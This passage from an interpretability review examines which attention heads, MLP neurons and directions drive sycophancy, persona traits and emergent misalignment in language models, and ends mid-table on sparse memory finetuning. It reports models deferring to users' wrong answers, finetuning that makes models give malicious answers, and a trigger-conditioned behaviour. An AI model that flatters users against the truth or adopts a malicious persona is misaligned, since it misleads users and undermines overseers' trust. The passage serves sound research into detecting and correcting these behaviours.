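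Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both altered runs, which suggests that they retrieve answers whether or not the user has stated an opinion. A separate group of earlier heads mattered only in the deceptive run. Classifiers trained on the outputs of these "opinion heads" could identify the user's wrong answer but had little success identifying the correct one.

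In Llama, restoring the four strongest opinion heads to their plain-run outputs lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 100 per cent to 13.5 per cent. The selection of questions guaranteed the starting rate of 100 per cent. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 per cent and reduced accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 per cent. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads, so not every model has a small set of controlling heads.

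The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied head outputs from one trivia question into an unrelated one, the late heads made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely. The opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. One would expect this if their output meant something like "the answer the user named", because that reference would do little to identify the first question's answer in another prompt.

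### Bare pushback uses different heads

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with other prompt formats to check that these heads respond to more than a letter in brackets. The table compares the early heads' effects in each format with their effects in the original.

| How the user applies pressure | Correlation with original effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
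| Names a wrong option after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Expresses doubt without proposing an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third format, the user might describe hydrogen as the lightest element instead of naming it. The same few heads still carried the user's opinion, so they don't just copy a word from the prompt. They also carry it on questions about chemistry, medicine and general trivia, and this breadth matters for the memory account.

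In bare pushback, the user states no preferred answer for the heads to carry. Several of the heads that mattered only in this format encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. They base this on classifiers and patching in a smaller set of cases. Gemma 2-9B gave in to bare pushback so rarely that only 12 examples were usable, too few to analyse.

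Adopting a user's opinion and giving way to a user's doubt are thus similar behaviors, but they depend on largely different attention heads. If one disposition underlies both, it must involve something besides these heads, such as later components that respond to signals from either set.

### Steering heads, MLPs and the residual stream

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) directly compared different parts of the network in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. Gemma 3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B answered TruthfulQA questions, then received bare pushback such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect.

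In Gemma, linear classifiers detected sycophancy with 99.6 per cent accuracy from the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3 per cent from MLP activations around layer 10. Only a few individual attention heads in the middle layers were highly informative. Genadi and colleagues then used the classifiers' weights as steering directions. The table includes two baselines: a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful, and steering with random directions.

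| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, % (Gemma / Llama) | Accuracy after pushback, % (Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 / 51.7 | 42.6 / 37.2 |
| System prompt | 40.7 / 37.5 | 48.1 / 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 / 42.7 | 42.7 / 39.0 |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 / 44.7 | 45.1 / 42.0 |
| Fitted direction, heads | 34.4 / 25.0 | 53.6 / 49.3 |
| Fitted direction, MLP | 43.9 / 44.4 | 39.6 / 39.8 |
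| Fitted direction, residual stream | 41.2 / 44.2 | 46.9 / 39.0 |

Steering attention heads reduced sycophancy the most in both models. In Llama, steering the MLP or the residual stream reduced it by about 7 points, but random directions reduced it at least as much, so the fitted directions seem to have contributed nothing. The classifiers' high accuracy on MLP activations therefore did not predict how well steering the MLP would work.

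The result for Gemma is weak. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If so, steering the heads reduced reversals from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90 in Gemma, and from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84 in Llama. The reduction in Llama is much harder to attribute to chance, but the advantage over prompting did not fully carry over to other questions. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, head steering lowered Llama's sycophancy rate from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent, and the system prompt lowered it to 58.3 per cent.

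This comparison is also weaker evidence about MLPs than it seems. Adding a fixed vector to an MLP layer's output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream immediately afterwards, apart from any rescaling in between. Adding one to a head's output also adds a fixed vector to the stream, after multiplication by the head's output weights. All three interventions are forms of steering that differ in which vectors they add and at which layers. None tests whether an MLP key responds to pushback or whether its value makes the model retract its answer. Genadi and colleagues also searched over the number of heads and the steering strength, which may have favoured the heads.

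While the model wrote its second answer, the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. The 32 least predictive heads spread their attention across the whole conversation. Some of the signal in the predictive heads may therefore come from an apology the model has already begun, so the signal may be a result of giving in to the user as well as a cause.

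Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier research improved its answers before and after pushback, but hardly changed how often it abandoned correct ones. Giving a correct answer and keeping it after pushback seem to depend on partly separate signals.

### Neurons that affect sycophancy

*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed support to the memory account. The team trained a classifier on sparse autoencoder features, used its weights to select about 3 per cent of what they call MLP neurons in Gemma 2-2B and 9B, and finetuned only those on non-sycophantic answers. In the 2B model, the preference for sycophantic answers fell from 91 to 50 per cent on questions about language-technology research and from 90 to 50 per cent on philosophical questions, but rose from 50 to 80 per cent on political ones. In the 9B model, it also fell on the first two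 tests and rose on the third, from 74 to 86 per cent.

Each question offers a sycophantic and a neutral answer, so a model choosing at random would score 50 per cent. The two large improvements in the 2B model could therefore mean that it stopped responding consistently to the user's view rather than learning to resist it. A baseline that finetuned 48 attention heads barely changed the scores on these tests, but it used different training data, so the comparison can't show that MLPs are the better place to intervene.

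O'Brien and colleagues selected indices in the vector that enters the MLP layer, then trained the weights connected to those indices. The selected units therefore also don't appear to be neurons in the sense of hidden units with a key and a value. In the toy model, selecting the first index would train the first number in all three keys and all three values. Their method seems to have changed a small part of every neuron in the chosen layers, so the result isn't evidence that a few neurons store sycophancy.

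*H-Neurons* (2025) is better evidence for the memory account. It identified a very small set of MLP neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, then scaled their activations. Increasing the activations generally made models more compliant on four tests, including one for sycophancy. We would expect such a broad effect if the neurons stored a general tendency to go along with the user.

However, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) later re-examined the selected neurons and found that they represent larger groups that fire together. Suppressing them affected accuracy more than suppressing random neurons, but no neuron was selected on all of the paper's three question sets. The paper tested hallucination, not sycophancy, but the problem applies to both. If many other neurons would have served equally well, the selected ones are a sample of a distributed signal.

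Liu and colleagues studied sycophancy with the same method they had used for refusal. When the user challenged its correct answer and proposed a wrong one, Qwen3.5-2B abandoned the correct answer on 36.7 per cent of 30 questions. After they ablated 20 neurons, it did so on none. Ablating 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the rate from 60 to 16.7 per cent.

The same circuit also helps the model correct false claims. Ablating 10 of these neurons in the 2B model reduced the rate at which it corrected false premises from 51.5 per cent to zero on 200 questions, while doubling their activations raised it to 88 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever it has just read, which would lead it to correct a user's false claim but also to retract a correct answer of its own.

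A simpler explanation for both the apparent cure and the apparent loss may be that ablation shifts the model towards opening with "Yes". For sycophancy, the method looks for neurons that affect whether the model's first word is "No" or "Yes". A model that opens with "Yes" keeps its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", but agrees with a falsehood when a user says "London is the capital of France, right?" The ablated 2B model opened with "Yes" in both situations, although in the London example it went on to name Paris as the capital.

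This can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B model also backed down less often without adopting the blunt "Yes, I am sure". But the tests could not rule it out for the 2B model. The first test challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. The second presented only false premises, so a model that always objected would also score perfectly.

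The neurons don't act independently either. On 16 prompts with false premises, ablating one of the top two neurons changed one response and ablating the other changed two, but ablating both changed five. As with refusal, a small group of neurons clearly affects how the model begins its reply, but it is much less clear whether the group stores a tendency to defer.

### Carrying an opinion and deferring to it

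The head-level results don't rule out a large role for MLPs, because Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream and individual heads but not MLP layers. MLPs at the user's words could help identify "the lightest element" as hydrogen before any head reads it. MLPs at the last token could respond to the opinion once it arrives there. As in the toy model, the measured effect of patching a head includes whatever later components do with its output.

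*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested MLPs directly by ablating 16 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B, one at a time, on 100 prompts. Ablation often changed how strongly a group of heads wrote along a sycophancy direction, so MLPs seem to supply part of what those heads use. Some layers promoted the model's preference for agreeing and others opposed it, which is poor support for a single store of deference in the MLPs. These results may also not apply to the opinion heads, because the study found its heads by contrasting correct with incorrect user opinions. Chen and colleagues argue that such a contrast probably picks out heads that track truth.

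A small formula separates carrying an opinion from deferring to it. Let $k$ be how strongly the model favours its own answer over the user's, $o$ the strength of the opinion signal at the last token, and $w$ the weight the model gives to that signal. The model keeps its answer when

$$k - w\,o > 0.$$

With $k = 3$ and $o = 2$, a model with $w = 1$ keeps its answer and one with $w = 2$ defers to the user. Both carry the opinion equally well, so the disposition to defer is $w$. Ablating the opinion heads sets $o$ to zero, which makes both models keep their answers, so the experiment can't show what determines $w$. It could depend on how strongly the heads write, on MLP neurons that amplify or weaken the signal, or on how much the later heads rely on the signal when they retrieve an answer.

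Chen and colleagues analysed only cases in which the model gave in, so their results don't allow a direct comparison with cases in which it resisted. Of the questions that Llama reliably answered correctly, only 32.8 per cent had at least one wrong option that could change its answer when the user endorsed it. On the rest, Llama kept its correct answer whichever of the three wrong options the user endorsed. If the opinion heads write just as strongly on those questions, resistance must come from later components or from greater confidence in the correct answer. If they write less, part of the tendency to give in lies in the heads or in whatever controls them.

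Their comparison of Llama 3.1-8B before and after post-training comes closest to measuring the disposition. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, so at least part of this route existed before post-training. Patching one of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads reversed 11.6 per cent of the opinion's effect on average, compared with 5.1 per cent for the same heads in the base model. For the answer-retrieval heads, the figure barely changed, from 11.7 per cent before post-training to 11.8 per cent after.

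Post-training therefore seems to have increased the share of the opinion's influence that passes through the opinion heads. Each share is measured against the total effect within its own model, so the increase doesn't show that the opinion has more influence overall. The share might have grown because the heads write more strongly, or because later MLPs respond more to what they write.

A model should still give a user's opinion some weight. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's statement can be valid evidence, so changing an answer in response may be rational. Removing the opinion heads could make a model ignore users who are right. Chen and colleagues checked accuracy on plain prompts, which contain no user opinions, so that check could not detect this problem.

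The memory account could still explain part of $w$. An MLP neuron might have a key that matches any conflict between the user's answer and the model's own, and a value that favors the user's answer. The neuron could not look up the answer that the opinion heads refer to, because that requires information from other tokens, but it could affect how much later heads rely on the reference. The key would have to work across subjects. Finding it would require patching MLP neurons between cases where the model switches to the user's answer and cases with the same kind of opinion where it does not, and none of these studies made that comparison.

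## Which components write persona traits

A persona affects a whole answer, including its tone and what the model claims to be, so a short list of words such as "sorry" and "sure" can't measure it. Researchers usually have a second model grade the answers for a trait such as malice or humour. They have used these grades to find directions for many traits, but there is less evidence about which components write along those directions than there is for refusal. The most detailed study scores attention heads only against the output of attention as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the MLPs contribute.

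### Persona vectors

The usual method for finding a trait's direction comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses it. It is a form of difference-in-means that compares a model's answers under opposing system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Five prompts tell the model to show the trait and five tell it not to. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 answers. Researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' means. They then steer with it at every token the model writes.

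While a model writes a cruel answer, its activations reflect the cruel words it has already written as well as whatever made it write them. This is a problem for directions averaged over answers, but not for those taken from the end of a prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided it by having Qwen2.5-14B read the same answer after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

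Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The sets overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets of the same size. Nadaf's directions also lay mostly outside the directions for writing style. This suggests that the model represents a speaker's character in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport.

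Izawa and colleagues found that answers became incoherent as they increased the steering strength, especially when they steered the model towards a trait. Yet for five of their six traits, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by no more than half a point, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Stable benchmark scores, which Arditi and colleagues used to check models after removing the refusal direction, are therefore weak evidence that an altered model still writes normally.

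### The direction of the default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's default character from the others it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, under five prompts per role. After discarding answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations to get a vector for each role, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

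Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The first direction ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models. The default assistant was almost at one end of this direction but well inside the range on the others. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

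Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify fully with an assigned role. When asked to play an economist, unsteered Qwen still said that Alibaba had developed it, but the steered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to prompts that assign them a harmful persona. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time.

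At least part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along it, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. In Gemma, the main directions of variation between roles were nearly identical before and after post-training, although both sets were computed from answers that the post-trained model had generated. The refusal direction in OLMo, by contrast, had only a weak precursor in the base model. Post-training may have created much of the assistant's character by moving the model along a direction it already had.

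The model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. It stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, and drifted away when they discussed emotional problems or the model's own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next answer's position. A persona therefore behaves partly like a state that the model recomputes from the text in its context, which helps explain how one line of instructions can override it.

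To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues put a floor $\tau$ under its projection on the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

With a floor of 5, a projection of 2 onto the axis is raised to 5, and a projection of 7 is left unchanged. Applying a floor cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four capability tests. However, it had to be applied at several layers at once, and the best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Later layers therefore seem to keep writing along the axis after an intervention.

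### Heads that carry a prompted persona

Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that write persona directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, using six traits: malice, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. They computed persona vectors for the residual stream and for the output of each attention and MLP layer. In the residual stream, a trait's direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant.

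They next steered each layer's output with the vector extracted from that output. A trait emerged strongly only when they steered the attention layer at the turning point or, for hallucination in Qwen, its neighbour. Steering MLP outputs did little. This test is more informative than ordinary steering because it amplifies what each component writes. On this evidence, no single MLP layer writes enough of a trait to bring it out, even when its contribution is greatly increased. Many MLP layers could still matter together if each writes a little, but this test would not detect that.

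Within the two attention layers, three heads contributed most for every trait. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by projecting its part of the persona vector onto the vector for the whole attention output, so the scores compare heads only with one another, not with the MLPs. When a system prompt asked Qwen for a persona, removing the leading heads sharply lowered the trait score while the model's answers stayed coherent. Removing random heads did not cause a sharp drop.

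Steering only the three heads also gave better control. Among settings that kept the text coherent, it raised Qwen's humour score to an average of 61 out of 100, compared with 18 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. It performed best in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models. In two larger models, the corresponding heads were spread over several layers, so the compact arrangement may not be typical.

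The design makes attention likely to appear the most important component. When a system prompt assigns a persona, only attention can move that information to the tokens of the answer. Removing the heads that carry it will therefore suppress the persona even if MLPs do most of the later computation. The default assistant character doesn't need to be assigned by a prompt, so different components could maintain it. These results are good evidence about how a model adopts a persona from its instructions, but much weaker evidence about the source of its default character.

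### Personality neurons

The case for MLP storage starts with *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Deng, Tang and colleagues studied the Big Five personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they prompted Llama 3-8B to answer questions as someone high in it and then as someone low in it. They selected the MLP neurons whose rate of positive activation differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two sets of answers. This gave about 20,000 neurons, apparently for each trait, or roughly 4 per cent of the model's MLP neurons.

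To make the model more extroverted, the researchers raised the activations of neurons that favoured extroversion and kept the activations of those that favoured introversion from going above zero. The table compares this method with other ways of inducing the five traits. The score adds a grader's marks for the high and low ends of a trait, so the maximum is 10. Human judges also ranked five of the methods, with 1 as the best.

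| Method | Average trait score | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|
| Changing selected MLP neurons | 9.43 | 2.27 |
| Prompt with a detailed description | 9.43 | 2.32 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 2.79 |
| Steering one layer of the residual stream | 8.20 | not ranked |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 6.93 | 3.40 |
| Finetuning | 9.61 | 2.37 |

Changing neurons worked about as well as finetuning and much better than adjusting attention heads. This result isn't directly comparable with Izawa and colleagues' result, which it seems to contradict, because Deng and colleagues changed thousands of neurons, mostly in the deeper layers, while Izawa and colleagues steered one MLP layer at a time. The heads also differ, because the attention method in the table chose its heads with a personality questionnaire. Both studies measure how well an intervention controls a trait, but neither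 measures what share of the trait MLPs write in an unaltered model.

The selected neurons don't meet the conditions for retrieval set out earlier. A neuron that is active on 50 per cent of tokens in agreeable answers and 39 per cent in disagreeable ones would be selected, although its key is hardly selective. Some neurons are more convincing, such as one in layer 15 that was mostly positive when the model was agreeable and mostly negative when it was not. But the activations came from answers that already showed the trait, so a neuron that responds to anxious words would be mistaken for one that makes the model anxious.

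Raising the activations shows that these neurons can influence a trait, but it largely bypasses their keys, as does fixing the firing strength of values in GPT-2. The experiment therefore gives more evidence about what the neurons can write than about when the model normally uses them.

Later studies have refined how neurons are selected but have not settled where traits are stored. *DPN-LE* (2026) keeps only neurons whose activations differ by a large and consistent amount between high-trait and low-trait samples. In Qwen2.5-7B, MLP activations for the two kinds of sample separated clearly from layer 14 of 28 onwards, six layers before the attention layer where Izawa and colleagues saw the persona direction settle in the same model. MLP neurons can therefore register a trait before the direction settles, but this does not show that they help produce it.

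*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) assumes that specific MLP neurons store personality, but finds that the number and depth of the neurons selected vary with the subject of the situation. If each trait had one fixed set of broad neurons, its location should change little between a question about technology and one about art. The variation fits better with each trait being stored as a collection of narrower entries. However, it would also arise if the method picked up neurons for the subject along with those for the trait.

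### A narrow lesson that changes the character

The two accounts are closest on emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour broadly changes a model's character. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20 per cent of samples for eight selected questions and 6 per cent for a wider set of 48. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this, so the code alone did not cause it.

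In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by finetuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder that had learned 2.1 million features from pretraining text to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after finetuning. From the thousand features whose activation had risen most, they kept the ten that best controlled misalignment when used for steering.

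The most effective feature activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt a rule-breaking persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the finetuned models behave better. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The OpenAI team proposes that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens those that would give it. Strengthening such a character makes the training answers more likely, but it also makes the model behave badly elsewhere.

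Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

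A persona feature can also warn of misalignment before it appears in a model's answers. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the standard test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This agrees with a finding from *Persona Vectors*, as reported by Lu and colleagues, that training can change a model's character by shifting its activations along trait directions.

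### Blocking the direction during training

If finetuning changes the character by moving activations along a persona direction, blocking that movement should prevent the change. Nadaf tested this by removing the persona subspace from the residual stream throughout finetuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 27.7 per cent with ordinary finetuning, 27.5 per cent with a random subspace removed and zero with the persona subspace removed. Adding the subspace to the original model, without finetuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned, and almost all of the text remained coherent.

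The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed the ability to play any bad adviser, rather than the link between one kind of bad advice and bad character in general. Removing the subspace after finetuning instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf's results come from one model and a single-author preprint. In the same model, finetuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than finetuning on the security-course version, so the original contrast did not reappear.

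Steering during training can worsen the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a seven-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction while it learned from harmful examples, and misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering: the weights change to write more along the direction, and the excess remains when the steering stops. This suggests doing the opposite, as in preventive steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training, so that there is less pressure on the weights to produce it, and removes it afterwards.

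Nadaf also restricted finetuning so that changes to the matrices that write to the residual stream could not write along the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. Training could presumably still change what earlier components wrote, which could then cause existing components to write along the persona directions. Similarly, post-training in the toxicity experiments left the toxic value vectors unchanged but made them activate less. For the memory account, this means that a new value vector can change a persona without pointing along the persona's direction.

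### How an adapter becomes a steering vector

Emergent misalignment doesn't need large changes to the weights. According to the OpenAI paper's summary, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to them. For the output weights $W$ of an MLP layer whose neurons have the firing pattern $g$, a rank-1 adapter gives

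$$W'g = Wg + c\,(a \cdot g)\,b,$$

where training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is a fixed scaling factor. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reuses the rank-1 set-up, gives this factor as 256, so a small learned change can have a large effect on the output.

The adapter's $a$ and $b$ are a key and a value in the broad sense. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to a firing pattern, and $b$ is what it then writes. The ROME method for editing facts makes a change of the same form, but it chooses a key that responds to a single subject and hardly at all to others. Ordinary finetuning does not require such a key.

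Writing $\bar{g}$ for the layer's average firing pattern over many inputs separates the response into a fixed part and a part that varies:

$$a \cdot g = a \cdot \bar{g} + a \cdot (g - \bar{g}).$$

If the fixed part is much larger than the varying part, the adapter adds nearly the same vector, $c\,(a \cdot \bar{g})\,b$, to every input. Suppose $a \cdot g$ is 0.9 for a question about cars, 1.0 for a request for a poem and 1.1 for a question about tax. The adapter's output for these inputs stays within 10 per cent of a constant steering vector. Training on examples that all reward the same trait does not favour a more selective adapter.

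*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports out-of-context reasoning in Gemma 3 12B, in which a finetuned model applies something implicit in its training data to quite different prompts. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in many invented situations that did not label the options as risky or safe. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker or as cautious.

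Among adapters trained only on MLP weights, one on the output weights of a single layer, around layer 22, did as well as adapters on every MLP layer. The single-layer adapter had rank 64, so it could have written in 64 independent directions. But the 40 vectors it added, at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, nearly all lay along one line.

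That comparison doesn't account for the length and sign of the vectors, so it can't show by itself that the adapter adds a constant amount. Better evidence is that an ordinary steering vector, which has no key, matched or outperformed the adapter on the same test when it was trained directly and added just before the answer. The vector extracted from the cautious model's adapter promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages, although "clarinet" was also among the top ten.

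A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input. In another task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared. Adding a fixed vector at the last token was enough to produce this behaviour on examples like those in training, though the model couldn't describe what it had learned. Patching suggested that the vector changed what the last token attended to, so that existing attention heads picked up the trigger when it was there.

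Separate training runs can produce similar directions. The OpenAI paper reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from one misaligned model and found that ablating it made many other misaligned models behave better. Nadaf compared three models with adapters trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Because the adapters changed both attention and MLP weights, this result suggests a shared direction in the residual stream but not a shared location in the MLPs.

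Separately trained vectors do not always agree. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors for a task about numerical functions several times with different random seeds, and the vectors had low similarity to one another even though they worked. Different writes at an early layer can presumably produce the same result in later layers.

### New traits and original ones

The risk experiment shows that an MLP layer can write a trait. Changing one output matrix, without changing any attention weights, altered how the model described itself on questions unlike its training data. This supports the memory account's claim that MLP weights can produce dispositions. It supports the direction account equally, because the change worked by adding a nearly fixed vector that the rest of the network could already use.

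This doesn't show that the model's original attitude to risk was in that layer, or in any MLP. The new trait is there because the researchers allowed nothing else to change. A steering vector trained at the same point worked as well, and it couldn't have held the original trait because it didn't exist before training. The adapter also fails as an example of retrieval, because its key matches nearly everything, which makes it more like a setting that is always on than a memory recalled by a particular question.

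Even for a newly trained trait, the components whose weights change need not be the ones that contribute most to it. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) examined adapters placed only on attention weights, in tasks unrelated to persona. MLP layers still accounted for 58.4 per cent of the measured effect, because they processed the altered attention layers' output. The effect of an adapter in an MLP could likewise depend mainly on later attention heads, as the trigger experiment suggests. Finding where the original character comes from would require removing parts of an unaltered model and checking which removals stop the assistant from showing that character unprompted.

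Recovery from emergent misalignment suggests that the original character can survive the training that caused it. The OpenAI team briefly trained a GPT-4o model on good examples after insecure code had made it misaligned. Thirty-five steps on secure code restored its usual behaviour almost completely, and the same number on correct health advice left only 0.5 per cent of its answers misaligned. Such a quick recovery, from examples on an unrelated subject, is easier to explain if the insecure-code training had outweighed the assistant's character than if it had overwritten it.

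## What each account predicts if later learning is confined to memory modules

Ordinary finetuning after release changes weights that every prompt uses, so learning one thing can damage another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One proposed remedy is to give the model memory layers and restrict later training to entries in their key-value tables. The attention heads and MLP layers behind the model's refusal, sycophancy and persona would then stay frozen. Whether its behaviour would stay the same depends on what the new entries add to the residual stream and which prompts retrieve them.

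### How a memory layer works

A memory layer replaces an MLP layer or sits beside one, and like an MLP layer it acts on one token position at a time. A trained matrix turns the token's residual stream $x$ into a query $q(x)$. The layer compares the query with the key $k_i$ of every slot (a slot is one key with its value) and keeps the set $I(x)$ of the best few matches, often 32. A softmax converts their match scores into read weights $p_i(x)$ that sum to one, and the layer adds the values in those proportions to the stream:

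$$m(x) = \sum_{i \in I(x)} p_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(q(x) \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \in I(x)} \exp(q(x) \cdot k_j)}.$$

This is close to the formula for an ordinary MLP layer but far sparser, because each query reads only 32 of perhaps a million slots.

Comparing every query with a million keys would be too slow. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues solved this in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) by building each key from two halves. Pairing two lists of 1,024 half-keys gives about a million keys, one for each memory slot. The layer splits the query in two and scores each half against one list, and a slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores.

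Suppose the layer has to find the two highest-scoring slots. In the first list, half-keys A, B and C score 5, 3.5 and 1, and in the second, X, Y and Z score 3, 2 and 0. The layer only needs to check the four pairings of A and B with X and Y. The best two are AX (5 + 3 = 8) and AY (5 + 2 = 7). No slot containing C can be in the top two, because replacing C with A or B gives two higher-scoring slots, and the same reasoning rules out Z. The search is therefore exact, and for a million slots it takes about a thousandth as many operations as comparing the query with every key.

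Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with up to 64 million memory slots, which hold another 128 billion parameters. Adding the memory raised the model's accuracy on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, from 7.8 to 20.8 per cent. Llama 2-7B, which took ten times as much computation to train, scores 25.1 per cent. Three layers read from one shared table of slots, so rewriting a single slot can change what is added to the residual stream at three depths. Replacing more than three MLP layers made the model worse.

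### Training a few slots at a time

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found that training every slot a batch reads still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as syntax. They therefore rank the slots afresh for each batch of new text. If the batch reads slot $i$ a total of $c(i)$ times, and $b_i$ of $B$ background batches read it at least once, its score is

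$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \; \log \frac{B+1}{b_i+1}.$$

The method scores memory slots with TF-IDF, the formula search engines use to find words that are typical of one document and rare elsewhere. The background for this comparison is 1,000 random batches of the kind of web text used in pretraining. Training then changes only the values of the top-scoring slots. It neither adds nor changes keys, so a "new entry" is an old key with a new value, and earlier training has already determined which inputs retrieve it.

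In the main test, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, changing 500 slots per step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, which covers other facts, fell by 11 per cent. The score fell by 71 per cent with LoRA, the standard low-rank adapter, and by 89 per cent with full finetuning, although neither method learned the new facts better. Lin and colleagues used a different optimiser for the sparse method, but report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser.

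Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, adapted the method to a finished chat model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They replaced three of its MLP layers with untrained memory layers, trained these on general conversations until the model recovered, and then taught it new facts. Besides TF-IDF, they tried ranking slots by KL divergence, which favours slots whose share of reads is higher in the new data than in the background. Each rule preserved old knowledge better than the other on one of the two tasks. A fully finetuned model learned comparatively little and still got worse at arithmetic problems. The paper gives these results only as curves, and full finetuning is a weak baseline here because the model hardly learned the task.

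*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, better-controlled test by the same four researchers. They trained the same model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting on trivia and on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical questions, % | Perplexity | Trivia, % |
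|---|---|---|---|
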